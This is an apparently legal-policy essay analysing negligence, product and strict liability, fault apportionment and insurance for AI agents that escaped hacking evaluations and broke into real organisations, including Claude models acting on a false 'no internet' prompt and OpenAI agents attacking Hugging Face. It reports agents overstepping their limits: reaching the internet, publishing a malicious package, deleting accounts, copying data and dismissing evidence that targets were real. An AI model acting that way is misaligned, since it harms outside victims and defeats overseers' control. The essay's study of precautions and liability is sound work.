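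A claim of unfair practice would have a better chance. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, one of which weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Anthropic could fairly say that testing how well a model can hack before releasing it is useful. But the open connection did not serve that purpose, and Anthropic has acknowledged that checking it beforehand might have prevented the incidents.

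The nuisance claim would be harder to win against Anthropic than against OpenAI. Anthropic was testing its models because it knew they could break into computers, but it did not know they had been reaching real ones. Whether OpenAI knew more is in dispute. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of an escape, while OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. A court might require knowledge of the specific danger, rather than of what the models could do. If it did, and the state proved that OpenAI had understood those signs, the court might hold OpenAI liable and not Anthropic, even though Anthropic, not OpenAI, had given its model a false description of the test.

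## When is it negligent to let an agent form a false belief?

Anthropic's false prompt would matter much more in a negligence case. A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would, even if nobody there knew anything was wrong. A company that Claude broke into would have to prove that Anthropic owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

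### Duty to a stranger

Anthropic had no dealings with the companies its models broke into, but negligence does not require prior dealings. Lawfare, a law and policy publication, describes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

Abungu (2026) thinks courts should use clear, general categories to decide whether a duty exists, and leave the detailed facts to breach and causation. Defendants often argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular accident, but under this approach that argument would not defeat a duty. California already does something similar. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a Ralphs truck driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a man died when his pickup veered off the road and hit the truck. The California Supreme Court asked whether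 stopping beside a freeway is, in general, likely enough to lead to collisions, not whether the driver should have foreseen that one, and it found that the grocery chain owed a duty. By the same reasoning, an evaluator that tells an agent to break into computers probably owes a duty to the owners of any computers the agent might reach.

### Two questions about breach

Suppose the locksmith's dispatcher types "41 Mill Road" on the order instead of "14", and the locksmith goes to number 41 and drills the lock. He has behaved sensibly, even though his firm was careless. With an AI agent, a court may likewise need to consider separately whether people set up the task carefully and whether the agent concluded what a careful actor would have.

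A reasonable mistake helps a human defendant, but when an agent makes one, it may count against the company that briefed the agent. If any sensible reader of Anthropic's prompt would have thought the internet was a simulation, the fault probably lies with the prompt and the open connection. Anthropic's later finding that its models explained away evidence points to their training instead, but also gives the company some basis for arguing that it could not have foreseen their actions.

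Under existing law, negligence depends on how people set up the agent, because only people and companies owe duties. Anthropic's staff sincerely believed that the test was sealed, but that is no defence. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) uses the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. It caught fire and destroyed the neighbour's cottages. The court did not excuse him for following his own best judgement, and held him to the standard of a prudent person.

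### Should courts judge the agent too?

Many laws depend on what a defendant intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that if AI programs have no intentions, companies might escape those laws by using software in place of people. They suggest that the law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Alternatively, it could require reasonable care from the people who design and use the program, even where a human doing the same thing would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly.

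Either way, an agent's false belief alone would no longer protect anyone. When Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on a public registry, strangers could foreseeably install it, so the law would presume that the model intended them to, even though it had called the registry a simulation.

Ayres and Balkin's premise that AI programs lack intentions is open to dispute. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. Ayres and Balkin, writing in 2024, limited their claim to the programs of the time, and an agent that takes 1,300 actions to get a package published is harder to describe as having no purpose.

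A more serious difficulty is that engineers and their employers would face the consequences, and engineers need protection from the fear of punishment. Ayres and Balkin say that the law considers what people actually thought in areas such as free speech because this fear can deter innocent and valuable conduct. They argue that software needs no such protection. Protecting engineers matters more when a prosecutor wants to imprison somebody than when a company has to pay for damage.

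*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) argues that suppliers of autonomous machines are probably strictly liable for injuries the machines cause, whereas people are usually liable only for negligence. This difference discourages automation even where it would prevent accidents. If a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would judge the machine's act as if a person had done it, instead of examining the machine's design. The supplier would still be liable if the act was negligent.

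Paul Ohm made a similar comparison at the Senate hearing in September. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face incident, they would read like a criminal indictment (quoted in Johnson).

A reasonable human tester given the same prompt as Mythos 5 probably would not have published the package, since Anthropic itself thinks a human would have realised that this was no longer just a test. The model's first steps onto the internet are easier to defend, because it had little evidence at that point that contradicted the prompt.

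Abbott had self-driving cars in mind, and his test suits hacking agents less well. It applies only where automation is likely to improve safety, and nobody has shown that an unguarded hacking agent is safer than a human tester. Comparing the agent with a person could also favour a careless company. If the agent behaved as sensibly as a person could after reading a false prompt, its act would not be negligent, and the victim would have to bring a separate claim over the prompt. A court that judges the agent's conduct therefore also needs to judge the setup.

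### What a precaution is worth

The best-known test of breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

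The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator plans a series of hacking tests and could pay $20,000 to check every route from the test network to the internet. Without the check, there is a 1% chance of an intrusion that costs somebody else $5 million. The expected loss is 0.01 × $5,000,000, or $50,000, which is more than the price of the check, so skipping it is negligent. Several companies then report that their agents have broken out of tests. A careful evaluator would now put the probability at 5%, which raises the expected loss to $250,000.

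This assumes the check always works. The table also shows, separately, a less reliable check and a more expensive precaution.

| Precaution (all figures invented) | Cost | Expected loss avoided at 1% | Expected loss avoided at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network check that finds every open route | $20,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Network check that removes a third of the risk | $20,000 | About $16,700 | About $83,300 |
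| Live monitoring that stops every intrusion | $150,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

An evaluator could reasonably do without the unreliable check or the live monitoring at 1%, but at 5% each is worth more than it costs. A company that had already made a perfect check would still gain nothing from monitoring, so each precaution has to be compared with the risk that the others leave.

A court should also compare the cost of a check with the expected loss across the whole testing programme, rather than from a single run, because one check protects every run on the same network. Anthropic's first review found intrusions into three organisations in 141,006 runs, or about one for every 47,000 runs. If each intrusion had cost $5 million, the expected loss would have been about $106 per run. A $20,000 check would cost far more than the expected loss from a single run, but it would pay for itself after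 about 190 runs.

Courts rarely have figures this exact, and juries usually hear only about reasonable care. The formula is still useful because it shows why a warning matters. The relevant probability is the one a careful company would have estimated at the time, which may be very different from the estimate people would make after an accident.

### What companies could have foreseen in 2026

In April, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a restricted environment and reached the internet. This was public evidence that a model could escape from a test, but weaker evidence that it would do so unasked, because researchers had told it to try.

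Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), including researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, published *ExploitGym* in May. OpenAI's agents were taking this test when they attacked Hugging Face. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a known software flaw and must turn it into a working attack. The agent retrieves a flag to prove that it has broken in, but it succeeds only if it used the assigned flaw.

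OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them without using the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226, 69 of them without using the assigned flaw. In these cases, the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. More rarely, it decided the assigned flaw was useless and looked for completely new ways in.

Voss (2026), a software developer, goes too far in arguing in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that OpenAI had helped write a paper "predicting exactly this behavior". The paper reported that agents found ways to attack the practice software other than the one they were assigned, but not that they attacked another company. A careful reader would have learned that an agent may not keep to its assigned method, so an evaluator should not rely on the assignment to contain it.

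The paper's findings on precautions are more damaging to OpenAI. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default safety filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it used any tools in 88.2% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an attack in the rest. Voss expects anyone suing for negligence to rely on this result, because OpenAI ran its July tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI could answer that testing with the filters on would have measured the filters rather than the model's abilities.

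OpenAI had also been receiving internal warnings since May, which it missed or misunderstood. Before resuming its tests in July, it blocked a known route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected server. These steps are evidence of care, although a claimant would say that OpenAI should first have found out what its agents had been using the server for.

The tasks were another hazard. OpenAI says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their message board during it. Removing tasks that might be impossible, or giving the agents a way to give up, would have taken little effort. But a claimant would still have to show that OpenAI should have recognised the danger before July.

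The disclosures of 21 and 30 July made it much harder for any company to call such an escape unforeseeable. Meta and Google later reported similar incidents, according to Tucker. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and several other groups sued five AI companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, among other things, that agents tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Elimu Kajunju's argument that companies can no longer claim ignorance is stronger in a negligence case than under the CFAA, because negligence depends on what a company should have known.

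This later evidence can't show what Anthropic should have foreseen before its own break-ins, which all happened before it read OpenAI's announcement. But a claimant may not need it. Anthropic had told its models to attack a target and had set no limits on where they could look for the flag. It is fairly easy to foresee that such a model may attack something real if it has an open internet connection. It is harder to say whether Anthropic should have suspected that the connection was open, though engineers knew about misconfigured networks long before AI agents existed.

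### Custom

Courts often look at what others in the same business do. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims against software developers, partly because the standard of care is hard to define. For hacking tests, a court could start with the practices of human security testers, who usually work from a written list of the systems they may attack. It could then consider whether anyone checked that the test was isolated and whether anyone monitored it live.

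Isolating tests from the internet already seems to be customary. Anthropic says that most of its cybersecurity tests have no internet connection and that it tells the model so. Live human monitoring seems less common. METR has testified to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

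A company can be negligent even if its competitors are equally lax. Rane notes that a reasonable person would not text while driving, even though the average person may occasionally do so. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm. With working radios, their captains would have heard the forecast and could have taken shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy without them, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible device. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held two eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a cheap, harmless test for glaucoma, even though specialists did not routinely test people her age.

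It may be negligent to test an AI agent without using an available automated monitor. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI therefore had a suitable monitor but was not using it in these tests. It might have been able to avoid spoiling the measurement by having the monitor alert staff without blocking the model.

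Industry custom can also help a defendant. Voss describes reduced safeguards as standard practice in tests of this kind. Anthropic defends the practice but says it is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". On that view, a company that removes one safeguard has more reason to check the others.

Both companies have tightened their procedures since July. Courts generally do not let claimants use later improvements as proof of negligence, because allowing it would discourage companies from improving. Claimants may find it easier to use Anthropic's statement that earlier checks could have prevented the break-ins, because it concerns what was possible at the time.

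### Causation

The claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened if the company had been careful. This is fairly simple to show in Anthropic's case, because its models used an open connection and closing it would have kept them off the internet.

It is harder to prove that the false statement in the prompt caused the break-ins. Anthropic says only that Claude might have behaved differently if told in the prompt that it had internet access. The replays of Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that a clear prohibition would have worked better.

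OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, so an ordinary network check might not have stopped them. A claimant would do better to argue that OpenAI should have kept its tests suspended or monitored the tests live. The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days, so even a slow response could have prevented some of the damage.

A defendant is responsible only for the kinds of harm whose risk made its conduct careless, but it need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove into a poorly protected roadworks site in New York. He hit a worker, who was badly burned by boiling liquid. The contractor was liable because it should have expected that a car might enter the site, for whatever reason. An evaluator might similarly be liable for leaving a hacking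 agent connected to the internet, even if it could not have predicted that the agent would dismiss genuine security certificates as fake. In California, section 1714.46 also prevents the evaluator from arguing in its defense that the agent caused the harm autonomously.

### Damage and the economic loss rule

A hacked company could prove all of this and still lose, because the economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the claimant had a special relationship with the defendant. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), gas leaked for months from a storage site near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost customers when thousands of residents moved out. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not sue in negligence for lost income alone. If a shop could recover, its suppliers might sue too, and there would be no obvious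 limit on who else could.

Most of a hacked company's losses are likely to be financial, such as the cost of investigators, staff time and new credentials. The company would have a better claim if the agent had damaged its property, but courts disagree about whether losing data counts as property damage. In a 2000 insurance case, a federal court in Arizona treated programming lost in a power cut as physical damage. In another insurance case, in 2003, the Fourth Circuit held that data and software were not tangible property. As with trespass, the company that Opus 4.7 attacked would find it easier to recover for the deleted account than for the copied chat histories.

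A good argument for an exception is that a hacked company is the direct victim, so compensating it would not lead to endless claims. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court allowed a hospital group's employees to sue it for financial losses after criminals stole their personal data from its computers. But UPMC had required its employees to provide the data, and Anthropic had no such connection with the companies its models entered.

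In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty of care to economic harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. The ALI Adviser gives theft and deceit as examples. But a person who honestly believed that a database was part of a simulation would not be a thief, so a developer could argue that an agent with the same mistaken belief did not behave like one either. Courts could avoid this problem by considering only what the agent did, not what it seemed to believe.

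### Is the model a defective product?

American product liability law makes sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. A design is usually defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate instructions or warnings.

Both theories could apply to an agent that a company sells. Suppose a hospital buys an agent to tidy up its network, and the agent deletes files from a neighbouring clinic's server, mistaking it for the hospital's. The clinic could sue the developer even though it bought nothing, because courts generally protect bystanders as well as buyers. It might argue that a better design would have made the agent confirm who owned a server before changing anything on it. If the developer knew the agent often made such mistakes, the clinic could also argue that the developer should have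 warned the hospital.

The clinic would first have to show that the agent is a product. The traditional definition covers tangible goods, and Fathom, an AI policy organisation, says that negligence generally governs harm from intangible services. Courts have begun to set this distinction aside. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. Even if the agent is a product, product liability usually requires injury to a person or property, so the clinic might recover nothing for purely financial losses.

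Product liability fits an unreleased model much less well. Under the American Law Institute's definition, which Ayres and Balkin quote, a product must be defective "at the time of sale or distribution". OpenAI had not sold or distributed its research model, and its customers received a more restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol than the version it was testing. Ramakrishnan lists internal use among the gaps in product liability, and prefers negligence partly because it covers how a company trains, stores and tests a model as well as what it sells.

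### Strict liability

American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, even if the defendant was careful. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and must carry a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful.

Courts apply a similar rule to people who keep wild animals. Jack Nelson's comparison involved an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked, but the owner has to pay even if the tiger escapes from a locked cage and mauls somebody.

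Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, according to Voss. He would also require developers to have insurance from the time they first use a model internally. A similar proposal appears in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published by Tech Policy Press. Supporters argue that whoever creates a risk for profit should bear its costs, and that a developer who had to pay the full cost would consider whether a test is worth running as well as how to run it safely.

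In the 1860s, the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* set a precedent for holding people liable when something dangerous escapes. Water from a new reservoir had flooded a neighbour's mine, and the reservoir's owners were liable even though they had not been careless themselves. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) applies the case to escaped AI agents, but notes that the precedent now covers only isolated escapes from land.

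Anthropic's incidents do not fit the American strict liability rule well, because an ordinary check could have prevented them. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago. The Seventh Circuit refused to impose strict liability on the manufacturer that had shipped it, because careful handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law was enough to encourage such care. OpenAI's case fits better, because its agents found flaws that even a careful company might have missed. But the rule requires physical harm, and neither company's break-ins are known to have caused any.

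Critics also worry that strict liability would discourage safety testing. Tests can reveal dangerous abilities before a model is released, but much of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing. If the developer had to pay for every accident during testing, it might run fewer tests than society needs. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it better accounts for benefits to outsiders. The objection is weaker if strict liability also covers harm from released models, because a developer that skipped tests would risk paying more in damages later.

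Other proposals would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. Ramakrishnan would let a victim take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime, or clearly fell short of what people can legitimately expect of it. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that victims of robots can get adequate protection without major changes to liability law. His title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine under which jurors may infer negligence from an accident that rarely happens without it. The doctrine would suit a stranger who has no access to the developer's records.

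Either form of liability could discourage companies from looking for past accidents. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and they could hardly have sued if Anthropic had never searched its records. Ramakrishnan thinks no change in liability rules can adequately fix this flaw. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their models' risks.

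## How would responsibility be divided among developer, evaluator and deployer?

More than one company can be careless in the same break-in. For instance, Anthropic wrote the prompt that misdescribed the network, which Irregular had built. A court would have to decide how much of the fault belongs to each company, and who pays if one of them can't. No court has yet divided fault for an AI agent's break-in. In August, Martin asked Irregular and three of its customers whether any victims were considering legal action, but none of the four responded (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

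### What each party controls

The developer trains the model, so it has the most influence over what the model does when a target starts to look real. It also decides which safeguards to remove for a test, and it sometimes writes the prompt. The evaluator builds the environment and picks the targets. By isolating the network and choosing names that no real company uses, it can prevent many mistakes about whether a target is real and whose it is.

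In ordinary use, the deployer gives the agent its credentials, sets its scope and monitors it. An agent without a login for the payroll system is less likely to open it by mistake. The user describes the task and may be the only person who knows whether the target is his.

A party's share depends on more than its control. Under the American Law Institute's 2000 restatement on apportionment, courts should consider how strongly each party's conduct contributed to the harm and how aware of the risk, or indifferent to it, that party was. An honest belief that a test was sealed is no defence to negligence, but it could reduce a company's share.

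### Who pays the victim

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns a percentage of the responsibility to each careless party, usually including the victim. Claude got into some systems through weak passwords and pages that required no login. OpenAI's agents used four outside accounts during the Hugging Face attack, and a Georgetown researcher said of this access that "the front door was left open", according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. If a jury blamed a hacked company for 10% of a $2 million loss, the company could recover $1.8 million in most states. A few states would bar its claim entirely. A defendant who broke in on purpose would have a much weaker argument for reducing damages because of the victim's poor security.

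Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full damages from any one of the responsible parties. A party that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the others, which is called contribution. The responsible parties, rather than the victim, therefore bear the risk that one of them is bankrupt.

States differ on when this rule applies. California keeps it for economic losses, which make up most of what a hacked company loses. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant who is more than 50% responsible, and Arizona has largely abolished it.

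A company that pays damages under the CFAA may have no right to contribution. Congress did not include one in the Act, and the Supreme Court refused to infer one from federal antitrust law in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981).

### Paying for a contractor's mistake

A company is generally not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, a business it hires that decides for itself how to do the work. The company is still liable for its own negligence, including giving the contractor careless instructions.

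One exception covers dangerous work. In *Bower v. Peate* (1876), an English homeowner hired a builder to demolish and rebuild his house. The builder promised to support the house next door and to pay for any damage to it, but his supports were inadequate and the house was damaged. The court held the homeowner liable. He had ordered work that was bound to endanger the neighbour unless somebody took precautions, so he had a duty to see that they were taken, and he could not escape it by passing it to the builder. The builder's promise to pay allowed the homeowner to claim from him, but did not affect the neighbour's rights.

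American courts recognize a similar exception, and its reasoning suits hacking tests fairly well. An agent told to break into computers endangers outsiders unless someone contains it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations as "unusually likely to produce the behaviors seen in these incidents". However, Anthropic wrote this after the incidents, and the American exception, like strict liability, applies mainly to physical harm.

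Courts also hold that some safety duties cannot be delegated. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly. The California Supreme Court held her liable for the crash even though she had no reason to suspect a fault. If a court treated the duty to seal off a hacking test the same way, Anthropic would have to pay for Irregular's carelessness as well as its own, even in a state without joint and several liability.

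Anthropic calls Irregular an evaluation partner, so a court would first have to examine their contract to decide whether Irregular was Anthropic's contractor. These rules would be harder to apply to the UK AI Security Institute, which chose its own exercise and was not doing a job for Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Dividing the fault between Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic wrote the false statement that Claude had no internet access. It attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but has not explained who misunderstood whom. The answer could greatly change each company's share of responsibility. If Irregular had assured Anthropic that the environment was sealed, Anthropic was repeating what its supplier had told it. If Irregular had left Anthropic to seal the environment, Anthropic would bear much more of the blame.

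Irregular's other customers had similar incidents, which suggests that much of the problem lay with Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reports that a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment also let OpenAI's models onto the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no access. One model broke into a real website because the site's domain matched the name of a fictional target. Meta also had an incident, and Irregular's spokesperson told Martin that all three companies had encountered "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Three customers are unlikely to have independently misread their instructions in the same way.

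Irregular also chose the fictional name that matched a real domain. It could easily have avoided the match by using an ending such as ".test" or ".example", which internet standards have reserved since 1999 and no real website can use.

Anthropic has made admissions that could increase its share of responsibility. It wrote in August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but it says this effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It now asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open, which would make a claim that there is no internet access false.

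Both companies could have watched the logs, and Anthropic says either could also have reviewed transcripts or network records more thoroughly. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic was describing how it repairs its procedures, and it said in the same passage that many factors had contributed, but a claimant might still quote the phrase.

Each party's share of responsibility would probably differ from one victim to the next. The matching name helped cause the attack by Claude Opus 4.7, but had nothing to do with the package that Claude Mythos 5 published. Anthropic's share might be larger in the Mythos 5 case because its model explained away so much evidence. Irregular would still bear some blame there, since the idea for the attack came from a document in the fictional environment with instructions for staff to install a nonexistent package.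 Anthropic's share might be larger still for the break-in by the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic's own software had disabled the command for ending the task.

### A $2 million loss

The figures in this example are invented. An agent breaks into a company during a test and causes a $2 million loss, and both the developer and the evaluator were careless. One jury might assign 60% to the developer for the false prompt, the missing scope and the model's behaviour, and 40% to the evaluator. Another might assign 30% to the developer and 70% to the evaluator for leaving the connection open and choosing the name.

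Suppose the first jury's split applies but the evaluator can pay only $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the other $1.7 million from the developer. Without it, the developer pays only its $1.2 million share and the victim loses $500,000.

Companies often agree in advance who will bear such losses. An indemnity clause is a promise to cover another party's losses, and it binds only the parties to the contract. Suppose the evaluator has promised to indemnify the developer for claims arising from the test environment, and the contract caps the evaluator's total liability to the developer, including contribution, at $500,000. The table shows what each would end up paying if both were solvent.

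| Who pays the victim first | Developer 60%, evaluator 40% | Developer 30%, evaluator 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | Developer $1.2 million, evaluator $0.8 million | Developer $0.6 million, evaluator $1.4 million |
| The developer pays everything, then claims from the evaluator up to the cap | Developer $1.5 million, evaluator $0.5 million | Developer $1.5 million, evaluator $0.5 million |
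| The evaluator pays everything, then claims contribution from the developer | Developer $1.2 million, evaluator $0.8 million | Developer $0.6 million, evaluator $1.4 million |

If the developer pays first, the jury's percentages make no difference, because the evaluator's share exceeds the cap in both cases. If the victim collects from the evaluator instead, the cap does not protect the evaluator, because it limits only what the evaluator owes the developer. In the second split, the victim's choice of whom to pursue first changes the evaluator's final cost by $900,000. A victim would probably pursue the company with more money, usually the developer.

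Whether a company can rely on a liability cap may also depend on what it knew. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit the damages a company owes for wilful injury. An evaluator could probably still rely on its cap if it had honestly overlooked an open connection, but it might not be able to if it knew its customers' agents were attacking strangers and let them continue.

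### An agent that strays into a supplier's system

An agent that a company uses to test its own security may attack the company's suppliers. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar warns customers of the security firm Sophos that this can happen without permission from either the supplier or the customer.

Suppose a retailer tells an agent to test "everything you can reach" on its network. The agent finds a saved login for a server owned by the retailer's delivery firm, assumes the server belongs to the retailer, and crashes it. The loss is again $2 million. The retailer chose the wording, left the login where the agent could find it, and did not monitor the test. A jury might hold the retailer 80% responsible and the developer 20%.

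If the retailer had listed its own servers, forbidden everything else and monitored the agent, most of the blame could shift to the developer. It would shift further if the developer had seen the same model ignore such limits and had not warned its customers.

The delivery firm already has a contract with the retailer running the agent, unlike the companies that Claude entered. If the contract forbids the retailer from interfering with the firm's systems, the firm can sue for breach without proving that anyone was careless. But the contract may cap the firm's damages or give the retailer a right to test parts of those systems.

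### A user who falsely claims to own the target

Suppose instead that a man falsely tells an online security service, the deployer, that he owns a clinic's website and wants to test it. The service's agent believes him, breaks in and destroys $2 million worth of records. The man is responsible because he deliberately caused the break-in, using the agent much as the burglar used the innocent locksmith.

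The service may be responsible too if it took his word for it. Many online services check ownership by asking a customer to place a code on the website, which someone without control of the site usually can't do. A jury might assign 70% of the responsibility to the man, 25% to the service and 5% to the developer, if the developer could have trained the model to ask for proof.

The service may have to pay more than its assigned percentage. Under the Restatement on apportionment, a party that negligently fails to protect someone from a deliberate wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's share. If the man has disappeared, the service might owe 95% of the loss, or $1.9 million. Its terms probably require users to indemnify it for false claims, but that promise is worthless if nobody can find him. If he had forged convincing proof of ownership, the service could argue that it had not been careless.

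| Case (shares invented, $2 million loss) | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier: vague scope, no monitoring | $0.4 million | $1.6 million | None separate from the deployer |
| Supplier: clear limits and monitoring, but the developer hid a known fault | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | None separate from the deployer |
| False owner: the deployer checked nothing | $0.1 million | $0.5 million, or $1.9 million if it must cover the user's share | $1.4 million |
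| False owner: convincing forged proof | Nothing | Nothing | $2 million |

A user can also be honestly wrong about ownership, for example by mistyping his own company's web address. Because he would not be doing wrong deliberately, more of the loss would fall on the service that failed to check. At a Reuters event in September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the notion of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. But he also asked whether an innocent user should have to answer for a result that nobody foresaw.

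### What contracts and insurance may not cover

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that customers and users could bring claims over the actions of rogue agents, and that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The prospectus also says that the legal framework is uncertain and that courts have not settled whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is not a prediction that Anthropic will lose.

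Ilia Kolochenko, a data protection lawyer quoted in The Next Web, thinks that the company operating an agent is "fully liable" even if another company supplied the model. He adds that suing the supplier afterwards rarely works, because the disclaimers in its contract are usually enforceable. But the deployer's claim against the supplier is only one of the possible claims. A retailer that accepted a developer's disclaimer may be unable to recover from the developer, but the delivery firm never accepted it and could still sue the developer directly if it can overcome the economic loss rule.

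The law firm Lowenstein Sandler emphasises the problem of proof. In the 2026 incidents, the victims were not party to the contracts, and the records were spread among parties with different interests in how they were interpreted. For example, Anthropic might hold the model's reasoning while Irregular held the network settings. Each company could use its own records to blame the other, and a victim would probably have to sue both to see all the records.

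Insurance may not cover the losses an agent causes. Standard American general liability policies exclude electronic data from their definition of tangible property, so they often do not cover its loss. In January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to these policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. Specialist cyber policies can cover intrusions, but their terms vary, and a policy that covers attacks on a company may not cover an attack by the company's own agent.

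Insurance may not be available for the largest losses. Anthropic warns in the public version of its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A $2 million break-in is a far smaller loss, so policy exclusions are likely to matter more than the industry's capacity.

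California law also forbids insurers from paying for an insured party's wilful acts, though it lets them cover negligence. This could make it risky for a victim to argue that an agent's knowledge was its company's knowledge. If a court agreed that Anthropic knew, through Opus 4.7, that it was attacking a real company, Anthropic's insurer could call the attack wilful and refuse to pay. Anthropic could presumably pay a $2 million judgment itself, but a small evaluator might not be able to.

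### A safe harbour for evaluators

A single $2 million judgment could close a small nonprofit that runs independent tests. That risk is one reason to consider a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions.

Existing proposals would not solve this problem. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. A developer can waive only its own claims this way, not those of a third party whose computers an agent attacks.

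Ohio offers a closer model. Since 2018, it has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence to certain negligence claims after a data breach. A legislature could give an evaluator a similar defence if an agent escaped from a test that met a published standard.

Good faith alone should not be enough, because a rule that protected any honest evaluator would have the same weakness as the honest-belief rule in criminal law.

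The practices Anthropic now asks of outside evaluators would make better conditions. An evaluator must verify that the network is isolated before every evaluation, and ideally have the model try to escape under close supervision first. It must confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look elsewhere for a solution when it isn't. Its prompts must state which targets and actions are in scope, and a monitor that has been given the scope must alert a human and end the run if the agent exceeds it. Anthropic permits internet access only in some cases, after considering with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

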